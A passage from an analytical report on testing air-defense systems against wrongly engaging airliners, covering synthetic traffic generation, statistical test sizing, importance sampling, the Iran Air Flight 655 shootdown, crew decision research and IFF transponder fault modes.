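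These models can easily produce a million different paths, but they leave out much of what an air defense would use to recognize an airliner. Underhill and Weinert (2021) state in *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* that the models give no information on how many aircraft fly in a given place or time. The uncorrelated models represent location only as a broad region, a class of airspace and an altitude band, so a generated flight follows no airway and has no destination. The paths in their study lasted three minutes, in which an airliner covers perhaps 40 kilometers, but a long-range radar may follow it for several hundred. Testers would have to take the routes and traffic density from another source and use the model for small variations in how each aircraft flies.

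The training data also has a gap, because the Lincoln models that Underhill and Weinert compared come only from aircraft with transponders. Engineers assume that these models can also represent aircraft without them. The evidence for this is indirect. A model built from ground radar data and one built from ADS-B data gave very similar results for single-engine airplanes, which suggests that the choice of equipment has little effect on how such airplanes fly. Underhill and Weinert were less confident about multi-engine aircraft. The assumption seems mild for an airliner whose transponder has just failed, since the failure does not change how the aircraft handles, but it does not cover how often such failures occur.

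### Checking generated traffic against real flights

Before building a generator, testers should set aside some real traffic and use it only for the final comparison. Holding out whole days is better than holding out single flights, because flights on the same day share wind and delays. If only single flights were held out, a generator could score well by reproducing the effects of a storm already present in the data used to build it.

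*Synthetic Flight Data Generation Using Generative Models* (2026) checks its synthetic flights against real ones in several ways. It compares distributions and correlations in the two sets of data. It also trains seven classifiers to tell real flights from synthetic ones. If they do little better than guessing, the synthetic flights resemble real ones in the variables that the classifiers receive. In another check, it trains a model on synthetic flights, tests it on real flights and compares the result with that of a model trained and tested on real flights. *Learning to Land Anywhere* (2025), which covers generated landing paths, warns that no single measure captures realism and that good statistical scores do not guarantee that flights make operational sense.

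The generator in *Synthetic Aircraft Trajectory Generation Using Time-Based VQ-VAE* (Murad and Ruocco, 2025) passes most of these checks but is still too tame. Murad and Ruocco trained a neural network on flights from Amsterdam to Milan and compared its output with flights they had held back. On a standard measure of the distance between two datasets, where zero is a perfect match, the network scored 0.0029 and an older method scored 0.7944. Correlations between variables such as altitude and latitude differed from the real ones by at most 0.02. They also flew the synthetic paths in BlueSky, which could follow most of them closely.

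However, the generated flights varied less than real ones in altitude and duration, especially during cruise. On a second route, from Stockholm to Paris, the network left out some rare approach paths and occasionally produced implausibly high speeds. Murad and Ruocco could make the output more diverse by raising a setting, but raising it too far could produce spurious routes. Leaving out unusual flights makes an air-defense test too easy, while a simulated airliner at an implausible speed may cause a false alarm that no real airliner would.

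Murad and Ruocco probably lost some of the variety before training began. They selected flights between particular pairs of airports and removed erroneous data points, as most researchers would. That selection would exclude a flight to Milan that diverted to Zurich.

Averages hide this loss. Suppose that, at a certain distance from an airport, 999 out of 1,000 departing airliners climb at 2,000 feet per minute and one descends at 4,000 feet per minute because it has lost cabin pressure. The average is a climb of 1,994 feet per minute. A generator that never produces the emergency gives an average of 2,000, which is only 0.3 percent off, even though it leaves out the flight that a battery could most easily mistake for a diving attacker.

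Testers therefore need to compare the extremes directly, for example by counting how many flights in each set descend faster than some limit. This takes a lot of held-out data. If an event happens once in 10,000 flights, a set of 10,000 real flights has a 37 percent chance of containing none, and testers would then wrongly approve a generator that never produces it.

For the rarest cases, a separate library of real examples is more practical. *Reference datasets for in-flight emergency situations* (2020) contains flights from 2018 to January 2020 that sent code 7700, with the planned destination and the actual landing or diversion airport where known. Testers can insert such flights into ordinary traffic far more often than they occur in reality, as long as they also record the true rate.

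Another useful check would be to run the air defense's own identification software on held-out real traffic and on generated traffic, and compare how often it labels a flight hostile. If it does so for 4 in 1,000 real flights but 1 in 1,000 generated ones, the generated traffic lacks something that affects this system's identifications, even if it scores well on every general measure of realism.

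### How many encounters a test needs

For counting, an encounter can mean one passage of a benign aircraft through the area where the battery could engage it. (Collision-avoidance engineers use the word for two aircraft that come close to each other.) If a battery goes through n encounters without a wrongful engagement, its true error rate may still be above zero, since the next encounter could have been the first failure.

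Let p be the chance of a wrongful engagement in one encounter. If the encounters are independent, the chance of no errors in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the solution is close to 3/n. A true rate above this bound would produce at least one error in more than 95 percent of such tests.

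After 100 encounters without an error, the upper bound on the rate of wrongful engagements is about 3 percent. At a site that 500 airliners pass each day, a 3 percent rate would mean 15 wrongful engagements a day, so 100 encounters show very little. The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one error in n encounters and 6.3/n after two.

The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and about 60 Patriot fire units in the 2003 Iraq war. It wrote that the possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot units were "in the millions", but did not publish an exact figure. If every flight had passed every unit once, there would have been about 2.46 million observations. Many flights must have stayed out of range of most units, while others may have passed the same unit twice.

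Patriot units mistakenly fired on two aircraft in that war. The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an encounter, and so does the number of error-free encounters a later system would need to show a lower rate.

| What counts as an encounter | Number in 2003 | Rate of wrongful firings | Error-free encounters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flight | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 | About 61,500 |
| One pass near a unit (assumed total) | 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 | About 1.5 million |
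| Every flight past every unit | 2,460,000 | 1 in 1.23 million | About 3.7 million |

The middle row is probably the most useful for planning, but its figure of one million encounters is an assumption. Two firings are also a very small sample. Over one million encounters, they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2 per million. A tester would need more than 12 million encounters without a firing to show a rate below the low end of that range. The encounters would also have to be as hard as those of 2003, when the Mode 4 identification equipment performed very poorly, so a million airliners with perfect transponders on their usual routes would not be a fair comparison.

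Requiring zero errors also fails many systems that are better. Suppose a new battery has a true rate of one wrongful engagement per million encounters, half that of the middle row. It would have only a 22 percent chance of completing 1.5 million encounters without an error. Testers who expect a modest improvement should plan for a longer test that allows a few errors.

Real equipment cannot run 1.5 million encounters one at a time, because at three minutes each they would take about eight and a half years of continuous operation. Simulation can run faster than real time, and a hardware test can put a hundred aircraft on the display at once, but both make it harder to claim that the encounters are independent.

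### Why repeated runs count for less

The 3/n rule assumes that the outcome of one encounter gives no information about the next. Repeated simulations can easily break this assumption. If the software contains no randomness and a scenario is run a thousand times with the same inputs, every run gives the same result. Small random changes to the radar noise help only a little if the airliner's route and the battery's settings determine the outcome.

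A hundred airliners in the same run are not independent, because they all face the same air defense crew, firing rules and weather. A tired crew or a faulty interrogator raises the risk to all of them.

Survey statisticians have a formula for data grouped like this. If testers run each scenario m times, for n encounters in total, the effective number of encounters is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Here ρ measures how alike the runs of one scenario are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. Suppose testers reach 1.5 million encounters by running 1,500 scenarios a thousand times each. If ρ is 0.1, the effective number is about 15,000, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 500,000. If ρ is 1, the effective number is 1,500, and the bound is 1 in 500.

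Testers cannot measure ρ well if they never see an error, so a careful report would give the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of runs. Adding new scenarios is usually more useful than repeating old ones. But even a million distinct scenarios share the flaws of the generator that made them. If the generator never produces an airliner with a failed transponder, more runs will not show how the battery treats one.

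### Testing rare cases more often

If a near collision has a probability of one in a billion, plain simulation needs billions of encounters to estimate it reliably. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous encounters more common in the test than in real traffic, then correcting the estimate for the change. Katz and colleagues describe its use for cockpit warning systems.

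The correction weights each result by the encounter's probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test. Suppose one airliner in 10,000 has a dead transponder and is off its route, and a battery wrongly fires at 1 in 50 of these and at no others. The true error rate is then two per million encounters. A simulation of 1.5 million encounters, sampled at their real frequencies, would contain about 150 such airliners and produce about three errors.

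Now suppose testers give this combination of faults to half the airliners in the test. A run of 10,000 encounters then contains 5,000 airliners with these faults and produces about 100 errors. Each error gets a weight of 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/5,000, so the weighted total is 0.02. Dividing that by 10,000 encounters gives the same two errors per million, from far fewer encounters and with much less random error.

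The result is accurate only if the weights are. If the combination of faults actually occurs once in 1,000 flights, the true rate is ten times the estimate, and the simulation will not reveal the error. The Lincoln encounter models cannot supply the frequency of these faults, because they do not include how often aircraft appear in a given area. It has to come from maintenance records, radar recordings or incident reports.

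Importance sampling can also miss a failure that the testers did not expect. Suppose the same battery has a second fault that makes it fire at one in 100,000 ordinary airliners. The true rate is then about 12 wrongful engagements per million encounters. The biased test includes only 5,000 ordinary airliners, so it has about a 5 percent chance of revealing the second fault. The testers will usually report two per million, with a narrow margin of error, when the true rate is six times as high.

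Some methods search for dangerous cases automatically. The cross-entropy method shifts the sampling over several rounds toward encounters that cause failures. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward, to look for the most likely ways a system can fail. These searches can find problems nobody thought of, but they may concentrate on the first weakness they find. Adaptive stress testing finds examples of failure but does not by itself show how often failures happen.

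Testers can partly guard against this by keeping a large block of ordinary traffic in the test alongside the biased sample. In this example, they would need about 300,000 ordinary encounters to have a 95 percent chance of triggering the second fault at least once.

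## Ambiguous tracks and Iran Air Flight 655

An air defense can have difficulty identifying a benign aircraft even when all of its equipment works. A track is ambiguous when the evidence fits both a benign aircraft and a hostile one. For example, an aircraft might take off from an airport that airliners and fighters share, fly straight toward a warship and not answer the radio. If airliners and attackers are about equally likely to behave this way, the evidence hardly changes the odds that the track is hostile.

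When the data on a track are ambiguous, reading them more carefully will not resolve the ambiguity. A crew can also misread clear data, for instance by reporting a descent when the display shows a climb. Crews need more evidence or more time to resolve an ambiguous track, whereas better displays, training or automatic checks can reduce misreading. Testers who do not distinguish the two problems will not know which remedy a failure requires.

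Flight 655 involved both problems. Investigators could separate them because the *Vincennes* recorded its radar and transponder data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the tapes with what the crew remembered and reported its findings in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

### From takeoff to the missile launch

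On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Airliners and military aircraft shared the airport at Bandar Abbas, about 47 nautical miles away, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. American commanders had warned their ships of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend.

Flight 655 was scheduled to leave Bandar Abbas at 9:50 a.m. local time but took off at 10:17, 27 minutes late. The distances, altitudes and speeds in the table come from the ship's data. Some of the crew's actions come from memory, so their timing is approximate.

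| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Speed (knots) | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | Just after takeoff | – | Labeled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | 232 | Checked the airline schedule |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | 303 | Made the first radio challenge |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | Reported a military code and a possible F-14 |
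| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | 350 | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | 360 | Held fire and aimed a fire-control radar at the aircraft |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 | Reported a descent; the captain decided to fire |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | 385 | Launched two missiles, which hit at 8 miles and 13,500 feet |

General George Crist, who reviewed the report as head of US Central Command, put the time from detection to the decision to fire at 7 minutes 5 seconds. Fogarty's timeline gives 7 minutes 8 seconds from detection to impact. The two figures cannot both be right, because they leave only 3 seconds between the decision and impact, and the airliner needed almost 20 seconds to cover the two miles between launch and impact.

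The captain, Will Rogers, had less time than either figure suggests. He knew of a possible threat from the air for about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time fighting the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information center, where the crew ran both fights.

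### Which evidence was ambiguous

Several facts about Flight 655, including its late departure, were about equally consistent with an airliner and a fighter. The operator responsible for identification checked the schedule but did not match it to the aircraft. Cox attributes this partly to the darkness in the room, a time-zone difference and the flight's delay.

Flight 655's transponder sent the civil code 6760 from takeoff to impact. Some of the Vincennes crew remembered 6675, which Fogarty attributed to faulty recall. Even the correct code would not have proved that the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft also used civil codes and sometimes flew civil routes.

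When the missiles hit, the airliner was 3.35 nautical miles west of its route's centerline, well within the 10 miles that the route extended to each side. This small, ordinary deviation counted against the aircraft because Rogers believed that airliners in the Gulf kept exactly to the centerline, and his air-warfare adviser's display showed the route as a single line without any width.

The crew also detected no radar signals from the aircraft. This was consistent with an F-14, which can fly with its radar off, and with the Airbus, which carried a weather radar that none of the three American ships in the area detected.

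The airliner never answered a challenge. Fogarty's summary lists five challenges on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one. Cox counts seven and three, and adds that the ship made none on air traffic control frequencies. The first challenge was addressed to an "unidentified Iranian aircraft", but later ones on the military frequency were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" and then an "Iranian F-14". An airline pilot who heard the later ones would have had no reason to think they were meant for him. Fogarty thought the pilot, who was climbing and talking to controllers, was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency. He recommended that future challenges include the transponder code, which a pilot could recognize at once.

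A crew can therefore cause some of the silence that it then treats as suspicious. Obeying a challenge could also be dangerous. On 8 June, another American ship, USS Halyburton, had challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly hit another civil aircraft.

### The military reply that came from somewhere else

The report of an F-14 came from a misreading. At about 10:20, the identification operator saw a Mode 2 reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. Flight 655 had no equipment that could send that reply.

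The operator had selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His IFF console accepted replies only from a narrow band of distances, called a range gate. The gate did not follow the selected track, so it stayed over the airfield while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric layers were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, and a military aircraft on the ground could have answered the ship's IFF interrogation. Fogarty's list of candidates includes the C-130, a transport, so the aircraft was not necessarily a fighter.

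This explanation is an inference, though a good one. The ship's main computer, which attached every IFF reply to a particular track, never recorded a military reply from Flight 655. Fogarty recommended changing the equipment so that the range gate would follow the selected track.

### Why the crew reported a descent

The aircraft's recorded altitude rose until impact. Yet in the last half minute before the decision to fire, the operator serving as tactical information coordinator reported that it was descending, and three others later supported him. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, so he relied on what people told him. His air-warfare adviser had a small readout that would have shown the climb, but relayed the reports without checking it.

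Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the mismatch. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. The coordinator had heard that the aircraft was an F-14 and that it was ignoring warnings, so he expected it to dive at the ship.

The Department of Defense investigation also offers a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have called out the distance, which was falling, and his listeners may have taken it for altitude. Numbers such as 14, 12 and 10 would sound like a descent in thousands of feet. He may also have confused the two values on his own display.

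The crew's memories are poor evidence for choosing between these. Several people remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty's team traced one such memory to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the plane was falling into the sea.

*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway's 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, set out a different hypothesis, based largely on interviews with Rogers. The Vincennes first gave Flight 655 the track number 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131, and the computer adopted that number without alerting anyone. Another ship then happened to use 4474 for a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft more than 100 miles away. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, somebody typed in the old number and read out the A-6's speed and descent.

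The tapes provide some evidence for this explanation. At about 10:22, one operator selected track 4474, the A-6, for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots. Some of the crew remembered the airliner flying at 445 to 450 knots, which is much closer to the A-6's speed than to that of Flight 655, which was never recorded above about 385 knots.

However, a single reading cannot show a descent, and most of the altitudes people remembered were far below 11,900 feet. Dotterway had no testimony from the operator who selected the track, and Rogers had an obvious interest in an explanation that blamed the numbering. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft shared a track number on the data link, but that would not exclude someone typing in an old number.

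Dotterway concluded that stress mattered less than Fogarty thought. Cox presents the track-number explanation as fact, but the evidence shows only that it is plausible. It is also compatible with scenario fulfillment, since one wrong answer about 4474 could have started the belief that the aircraft was descending, and the expectation of an attack could have sustained it.

### What the crew had practiced

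The Navy ordered the Vincennes to the Gulf on 20 April 1988, and the ship left five days later. Because of the rush, it missed two regional exercises off California and Hawaii that ships normally completed first. In an earlier one in February, the crew had practiced against shore-based missiles, small boats and terrorist aircraft. If the missed exercises also concentrated on attackers, they might not have helped much.

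During an exercise in the Philippines on 9 May, the crew practiced picking out attacking aircraft from the normal air traffic around Clark Air Base. The ship also completed three exercises on the rules of engagement that month. Fogarty judged the crew adequately trained, although the officer serving as anti-air warfare coordinator had not finished qualifying for that post.

Daily work in the Gulf gave crews a different sort of training. From 2 June to 2 July, the American task force issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. Yet in one week of July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the control center in Oman, or about 7,600 a month at that rate. The comparison is rough because the center and the ships did not cover exactly the same airspace.

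American crews had thus learned to leave nearly all airliners alone, and almost every aircraft they did challenge was military. When a crew challenged Flight 655, its experience gave it reason to think the aircraft was probably not an airliner. A test could expose the habit of assuming that challenged aircraft are military by including many airliners that come close enough, or look odd enough, for the crew to challenge them.

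Fogarty similarly recommended that some target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with the right transponder codes, close to simulated attackers. Alternatively, aircraft that normally played the enemy could play airliners. This is an early public proposal for including benign aircraft in air-defense tests.

### Whether the errors decided the outcome

Fogarty concluded that Rogers acted prudently given the reports he received, and recommended no discipline. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed and argued that the errors were probably not decisive. Without the F-14 report, he reasoned, the track would still have been "unidentified, assumed hostile". An attacker could send a civil code or fly in an air route, so neither would have ruled out an attack. A climbing aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked within the next nine miles.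 In Crowe's view, the gun battle, the approach from a military airfield, the unanswered warnings and the lack of time left Rogers no prudent alternative.

General Crist disagreed about the altitude, writing that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty's own opinions support this view. He thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer, and he called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

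Crowe's first public account had also relied on the errors he later played down. He had told the press that the aircraft was outside its air route and diving at more than 500 miles per hour, and that there were electronic signs of an F-14. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted all four claims.

The crew of the Sides tracked the same aircraft, and its captain, David Carlson, saw a steady climb and no sign of an F-14's radar and judged the aircraft to be harmless. According to Cox, he did not pass this on because he assumed the Vincennes had a better picture. But the airliner was not heading straight for the Sides, and Carlson was not in a gun battle, so his judgment does not prove that Rogers could have reached the same conclusion in the same time.

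Later critics focused on why Rogers had so little time. Cox reports that the commanders of nearby ships blamed his aggressive pursuit of the gunboats, which had taken the Vincennes into Iranian territorial waters. The first public version of the investigation left this out, and Crowe later admitted that his statement about international waters was wrong.

If Crowe was right about the errors, correct altitude and IFF reports would not have saved the airliner. The fault would then lie in treating an unidentified aircraft as hostile by default and in setting a distance at which someone had to decide whether to fire. The evidence against his view is stronger on altitude than on the F-14 report, because a steady climb is hard to explain as an attack on a ship. Testers can recreate the situation of 3 July 1988 with and without each error.

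### Building test scenarios from the case

Testers can feed some of the conditions to any air defense as data, but others arise only when people are busy, tired or expecting an attack. The table is a proposal based on Fogarty's findings.

| Condition in 1988 | How to inject it | Data or loaded crew |
|---|---|---|
| Departure 27 minutes late | Delay the flight but leave the schedule unchanged | Data |
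| Airport shared with fighters | Start the track there, with fighters on the ground | Data |
| 3.35 nautical miles off the centerline | Shift the flight path | Data |
| No radar signal detected | Leave out the weather radar | Data |
| No answer to challenges | Have the person playing the pilot stay silent | Data for software; radio play for a crew |
| Military reply from the airfield | Simulate a second transponder on the ground | Data, plus a real IFF console and operator |
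| Warnings of an attack | Brief the crew, or raise the software's alert setting | Both |
| Gunboats, jammed gun, hard turns | Run a second fight with noise and equipment failures | Loaded crew |
| Reported descent during a climb | Keep the altitude data correct and record what the crew reports | Loaded crew |

Testers can easily misrepresent the military reply by adding a Mode 2 code to the airliner's track. This makes the data wrong, whereas in 1988 the main computer's data were right and a person linked an unrelated reply to the airliner. Feeding the system a false descent is a worthwhile test, but it also tests a different fault from the one in 1988, because the computer's altitude data were right too.

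Testers cannot force a crew to misread a display, so the false report that the aircraft is descending may not occur in every run. An actor could instead give that report on the internal voice circuit. This would show whether the rest of the crew check the report, but not how often such reports arise.

Testers could first replay the recorded flight, then change one cue at a time. They might move the airliner from the route's centerline to 2, 4, 8 and 11 miles away. If the software stops classifying it as an airliner at 3 miles, its definition of a route is as narrow as Rogers's was. Other runs could remove the delay, have the pilot answer on the second call, or start the airliner 80 miles away to give the crew more time.

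Tests that change one cue at a time can miss the effects of combinations. Being off the centerline may not matter by itself, but may change the decision when the aircraft is also late and silent. Seven cues with two settings each give 128 combinations, which software can run in an afternoon. Human crews can't, so testers would have to use the software results to choose a few combinations for them.

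Testers could examine Crowe's argument by running crews through two versions of the scenario, one with correct altitude reports and one with incorrect reports. If correct reports cut the share of crews that fire from 80 percent to 40 percent, testers would need about 20 crews per version to have a good chance of detecting even this large an effect. They would also have to disguise the setting, because naval officers know about the Vincennes.

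Tests should also pair every ambiguous airliner with an attacker that produces exactly the same data up to some point. For example, both could fly the path of Flight 655 until 15 miles from the ship, where the attacker begins to dive. No system can tell them apart before then except by luck, and one that fires at the attacker at 20 miles must also fire at the airliner. Testers should therefore accept "unknown" as the correct label until the tracks differ. They can measure what the system does to get more evidence and how long it can wait and still stop the attacker.

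Bryant (2009) ran laboratory experiments with a related design, in which people learned to tell friend from foe using cues that were only probabilistically linked to each. When testers set those probabilities themselves, they can calculate the best possible score and avoid blaming a crew or a machine for errors that were unavoidable given the data.

### TADMUS and decisions under stress

The Navy responded to the shootdown with a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes how the program studied captains and their tactical action officers, who direct a ship's weapons.

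An analysis of how these officers work found that they rarely compare explanations for what they see. In 87 percent of the exchanges of information about the situation, they matched events to patterns they already knew, and in 12 percent they built a new story to explain the events. They chose what to do in much the same way, by recognizing a standard tactic that fitted the rules of engagement.

Baseline tests in simulators then produced errors that strongly resembled those on the Vincennes. Experienced officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. They also kept their first judgment of a threat after new information contradicted it. These results make scenario fulfillment a more believable explanation of the crew's errors in 1988, because they do not depend on the memories of people under investigation. They also show that confusing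 a climb with a descent was not unique to the Vincennes crew.

The researchers built a display meant to reduce these errors. It plotted each aircraft's past altitude and distance and listed the evidence for and against the current threat assessment. An arrow showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, information that Rogers's large screens lacked.

Eight expert teams tried an early version of the display in a simulator. Each team ran two scenarios with it and two without, in a balanced order so that practice would not favor either condition. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many aircraft, little time and a significant number of ambiguous tracks. With the display, teams needed less discussion to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

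None of these three main results measures how often crews wrongly engaged aircraft. More defensive action is an improvement only if the threats are real, and a display that helps crews act faster could be dangerous if they have misidentified an airliner. With eight teams, the experiment could not have measured a rare error. Morrison and colleagues also could not determine how much each part of the display contributed, so the study does not show whether the arrow alone would prevent a false report of descent.

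### Which cues operators use

Later Navy research looked more closely at the evidence operators rely on. For *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher studied operators who had served at sea in air-defense roles on Aegis ships for an average of three and a half years. They identified 18 cues, of which the operators typically used between 6 and 13 for any one aircraft. The six most important were, in order, where the aircraft came from, its IFF mode, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from an air route and its radar signals.

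Operators began with a template, a set of expectations for a type of aircraft such as an airliner. They checked the cues in a fairly fixed order and rated the aircraft as more threatening the less it fitted the template. They showed no sign of switching templates when the data conflicted. In about 36 percent of cases with unexpected data, they explained the data in a way that let them keep the template. A single surprising value among the six main cues could still change the threat rating.

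The crew of the Vincennes had taken all six cues as signs that Flight 655 was hostile. It came from an airfield that fighters used, seemed to send a military IFF code, appeared after warnings of an attack, was supposedly descending, flew off the centerline of its air route and gave off no radar signal. Correct readings would have changed only the IFF mode and the altitude. The other four cues would have stayed ambiguous or counted against the flight, though knowing the route's true width would have made its distance from the centerline less suspicious.

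Liebhaber and Feher describe an algorithm that follows the same steps. It checks the six main cues first and continues to the others only if something is unexpected. Each cue's value raises or lowers the threat rating, which runs from 1 to 7. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and 500 knots adds 1.8. The algorithm's ratings had a correlation of 0.708 with those of 17 experienced officers, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

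That result is weaker than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.022 implies that the correlation rests on only about ten data points, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.93. More importantly, the correlation measures agreement with officers, not accuracy. If officers overrate the danger of a late airliner off the centerline of its airway, an algorithm that copies them well will too. To measure accuracy, testers would have to compare the algorithm's ratings with what each aircraft really was, using many benign tracks with conflicting cues.

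The findings are more useful for simulating the people in a test. Designers at the Naval Postgraduate School drew on them for *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense*. A simulated operator who keeps the first template and explains away conflicting data would be more realistic than one who approves each launch after a fixed delay. But Liebhaber and Feher did not study how operators choose the first template, a choice that on the Vincennes came from one stray IFF reply. Testers would therefore still have to make that choice themselves or put real people at the consoles.

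## Missing, wrong and misassigned identification replies

The stray reply that misled the Vincennes crew was one of several IFF faults that can happen without deliberate deception. An exchange can fail at the interrogator, at the transponder, on the reply's way back, or when a computer or operator assigns the reply to a track, and each failure can look different at the battery.

The simulation methods in the table are proposals based on how the equipment works.

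| Fault | What the air defense sees | How long it lasts and whom it affects | How to simulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transponder failed or off | A radar echo with no reply in any mode | Often the whole flight; one aircraft | Remove all of that aircraft's replies, to every interrogator |
| Wrong or expired key | No valid encrypted reply, but a normal civil code and altitude | Until the crew loads the right key; possibly a whole squadron | Put an old key in a real transponder, or remove only the Mode 4 or Mode 5 replies |
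| Wrong civil code | A code that matches no flight plan, or another flight's | Until someone notices; one aircraft | Change the Mode 3 code and nothing else |
| Antenna blocked in a turn | Replies that stop as the aircraft banks, then return | Seconds; only interrogators on one side | Calculate from bank angle and heading when the airframe is in the way |
| Interrogator fault | No replies from anyone, or old replies that stay on the display | Until repair; every aircraft the unit queries | Disconnect or delay the interrogator's output |
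| Overlapping replies | Garbled or missing codes | While two aircraft stay close together | Add the two signals before they reach the receiver |
| Overloaded transponder | Replies that stop on many aircraft at once | Seconds to minutes; a whole area | Limit how many queries each simulated transponder can answer |
| Valid reply on the wrong track | A genuine code next to the wrong aircraft | Until someone corrects it; two tracks | Fly two aircraft close together and let the real equipment assign the replies |

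If testers simulate all of these faults as "no reply", they remove evidence that a real battery would have. A fighter sends nothing if its whole IFF system has lost power, as probably happened to the Tornado in 2003, but a fighter with an expired key still sends a civil code and its altitude, which the battery could check with air traffic controllers.

Mode 3 replies from two aircraft in the same beam overlap when the aircraft's distances from the interrogator differ by less than about 3 kilometers. Each reply lasts about 20 microseconds, in which a radio signal travels about 6 kilometers, and the difference in distance counts twice because the signal travels out and back. Mode 5 transponders wait for a short random time before replying, to prevent distorted replies from aircraft close together, according to DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*. Two replies that overlap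 after one query will therefore probably be readable after the next.

A valid reply can be assigned to the wrong track even when no signal is missing or false. An interrogator beam 3 degrees wide is about 5 kilometers across at a range of 100 kilometers, so it can contain several aircraft, and the computer must determine which one replied. If it assigns a fighter's reply to a nearby attack drone, the fighter appears not to have replied and the drone appears friendly. Testers should therefore check how the system labels both aircraft.

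### Faults in civil transponders

Airliners have transponder faults too. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, ranked flying without a working transponder among its top five operational safety priorities for 2013 and 2014. It based its safety study on a set of generic scenarios, an approach that air-defense testers could also use.

Some replies are missing because of a simple oversight. Stanley (2014), in *EUROCONTROL Top 5 Safety Priorities*, describes an American airliner that flew undetected for several minutes after departure because nobody had switched on its transponder. It came horizontally close to three other aircraft. A battery near the airport would have detected an aircraft that did not reply at first and then suddenly did. A test can reproduce this and check whether the battery, if it had been treating the aircraft as suspicious, stops doing so once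 the replies begin.

Other failures are intermittent. EASA's *Mode S Transponder* (2011), a bulletin from the European aviation safety regulator, warned about complete and intermittent loss of detection. SKYbrary's *Aircraft Mode S Transponders*, a page on an aviation safety site, lists control panels with loose connections that could interrupt transmission. It also lists transponders that sent incorrect data about the altitude the crew had selected.

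A fault can also affect replies to only some types of query. According to SKYbrary's *Funkwerk Avionics TRT600 Transponders*, a design flaw made one transponder model disappear intermittently from Mode S radars, although it still replied correctly to queries that used only Modes A and C. A simulation with a single on-off switch for each transponder could not reproduce this.

If a civil aircraft's reply is missing, the battery may also lack the aircraft's altitude. Air traffic control radar that relies on echoes alone gives only an aircraft's horizontal position (EUROCONTROL, 2016). Many air-defense radars measure height themselves, but a unit that gets its data on civil traffic from air traffic control would lose the altitude along with the code.

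### Why three missed replies may be no better than one

Suppose a friendly aircraft fails to answer 5 percent of queries. If the failures are independent, the chance that it fails to answer three in a row is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. A crew could reasonably conclude that an aircraft almost certainly isn't a friend if it doesn't answer three queries in a row.

A dead transponder fails every query. Suppose that 0.5 percent of friendly aircraft have dead transponders and that the rest miss about 4.5 percent of queries at random. A single query then fails about 5 percent of the time, but the chance of three failures in a row is about 0.0051, or 41 times as high as if every aircraft independently missed 5 percent of queries. Almost all of that chance comes from the dead transponders, so asking ten times instead of three would hardly reduce it.

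Temporary loss of replies has a similar effect. Suppose replies are missing 5 percent of the time, in gaps that average one minute, and the battery sends a query every 5 seconds. If one query fails, the next has an 11 in 12 chance of failing too, so the chance of three failures in a row is 0.05 × 11/12 × 11/12, or about 4.2 percent.

| Cause of silence, each giving 5 percent failures per query | Friendly aircraft silent three times, per 100,000 |
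|---|---|
| Independent random failures | About 13 |
| 0.5 percent of transponders dead, plus random failures | About 510 |
| Silent spells averaging one minute | About 4,200 |
| 5 percent of transponders dead, the rest perfect | 5,000 |

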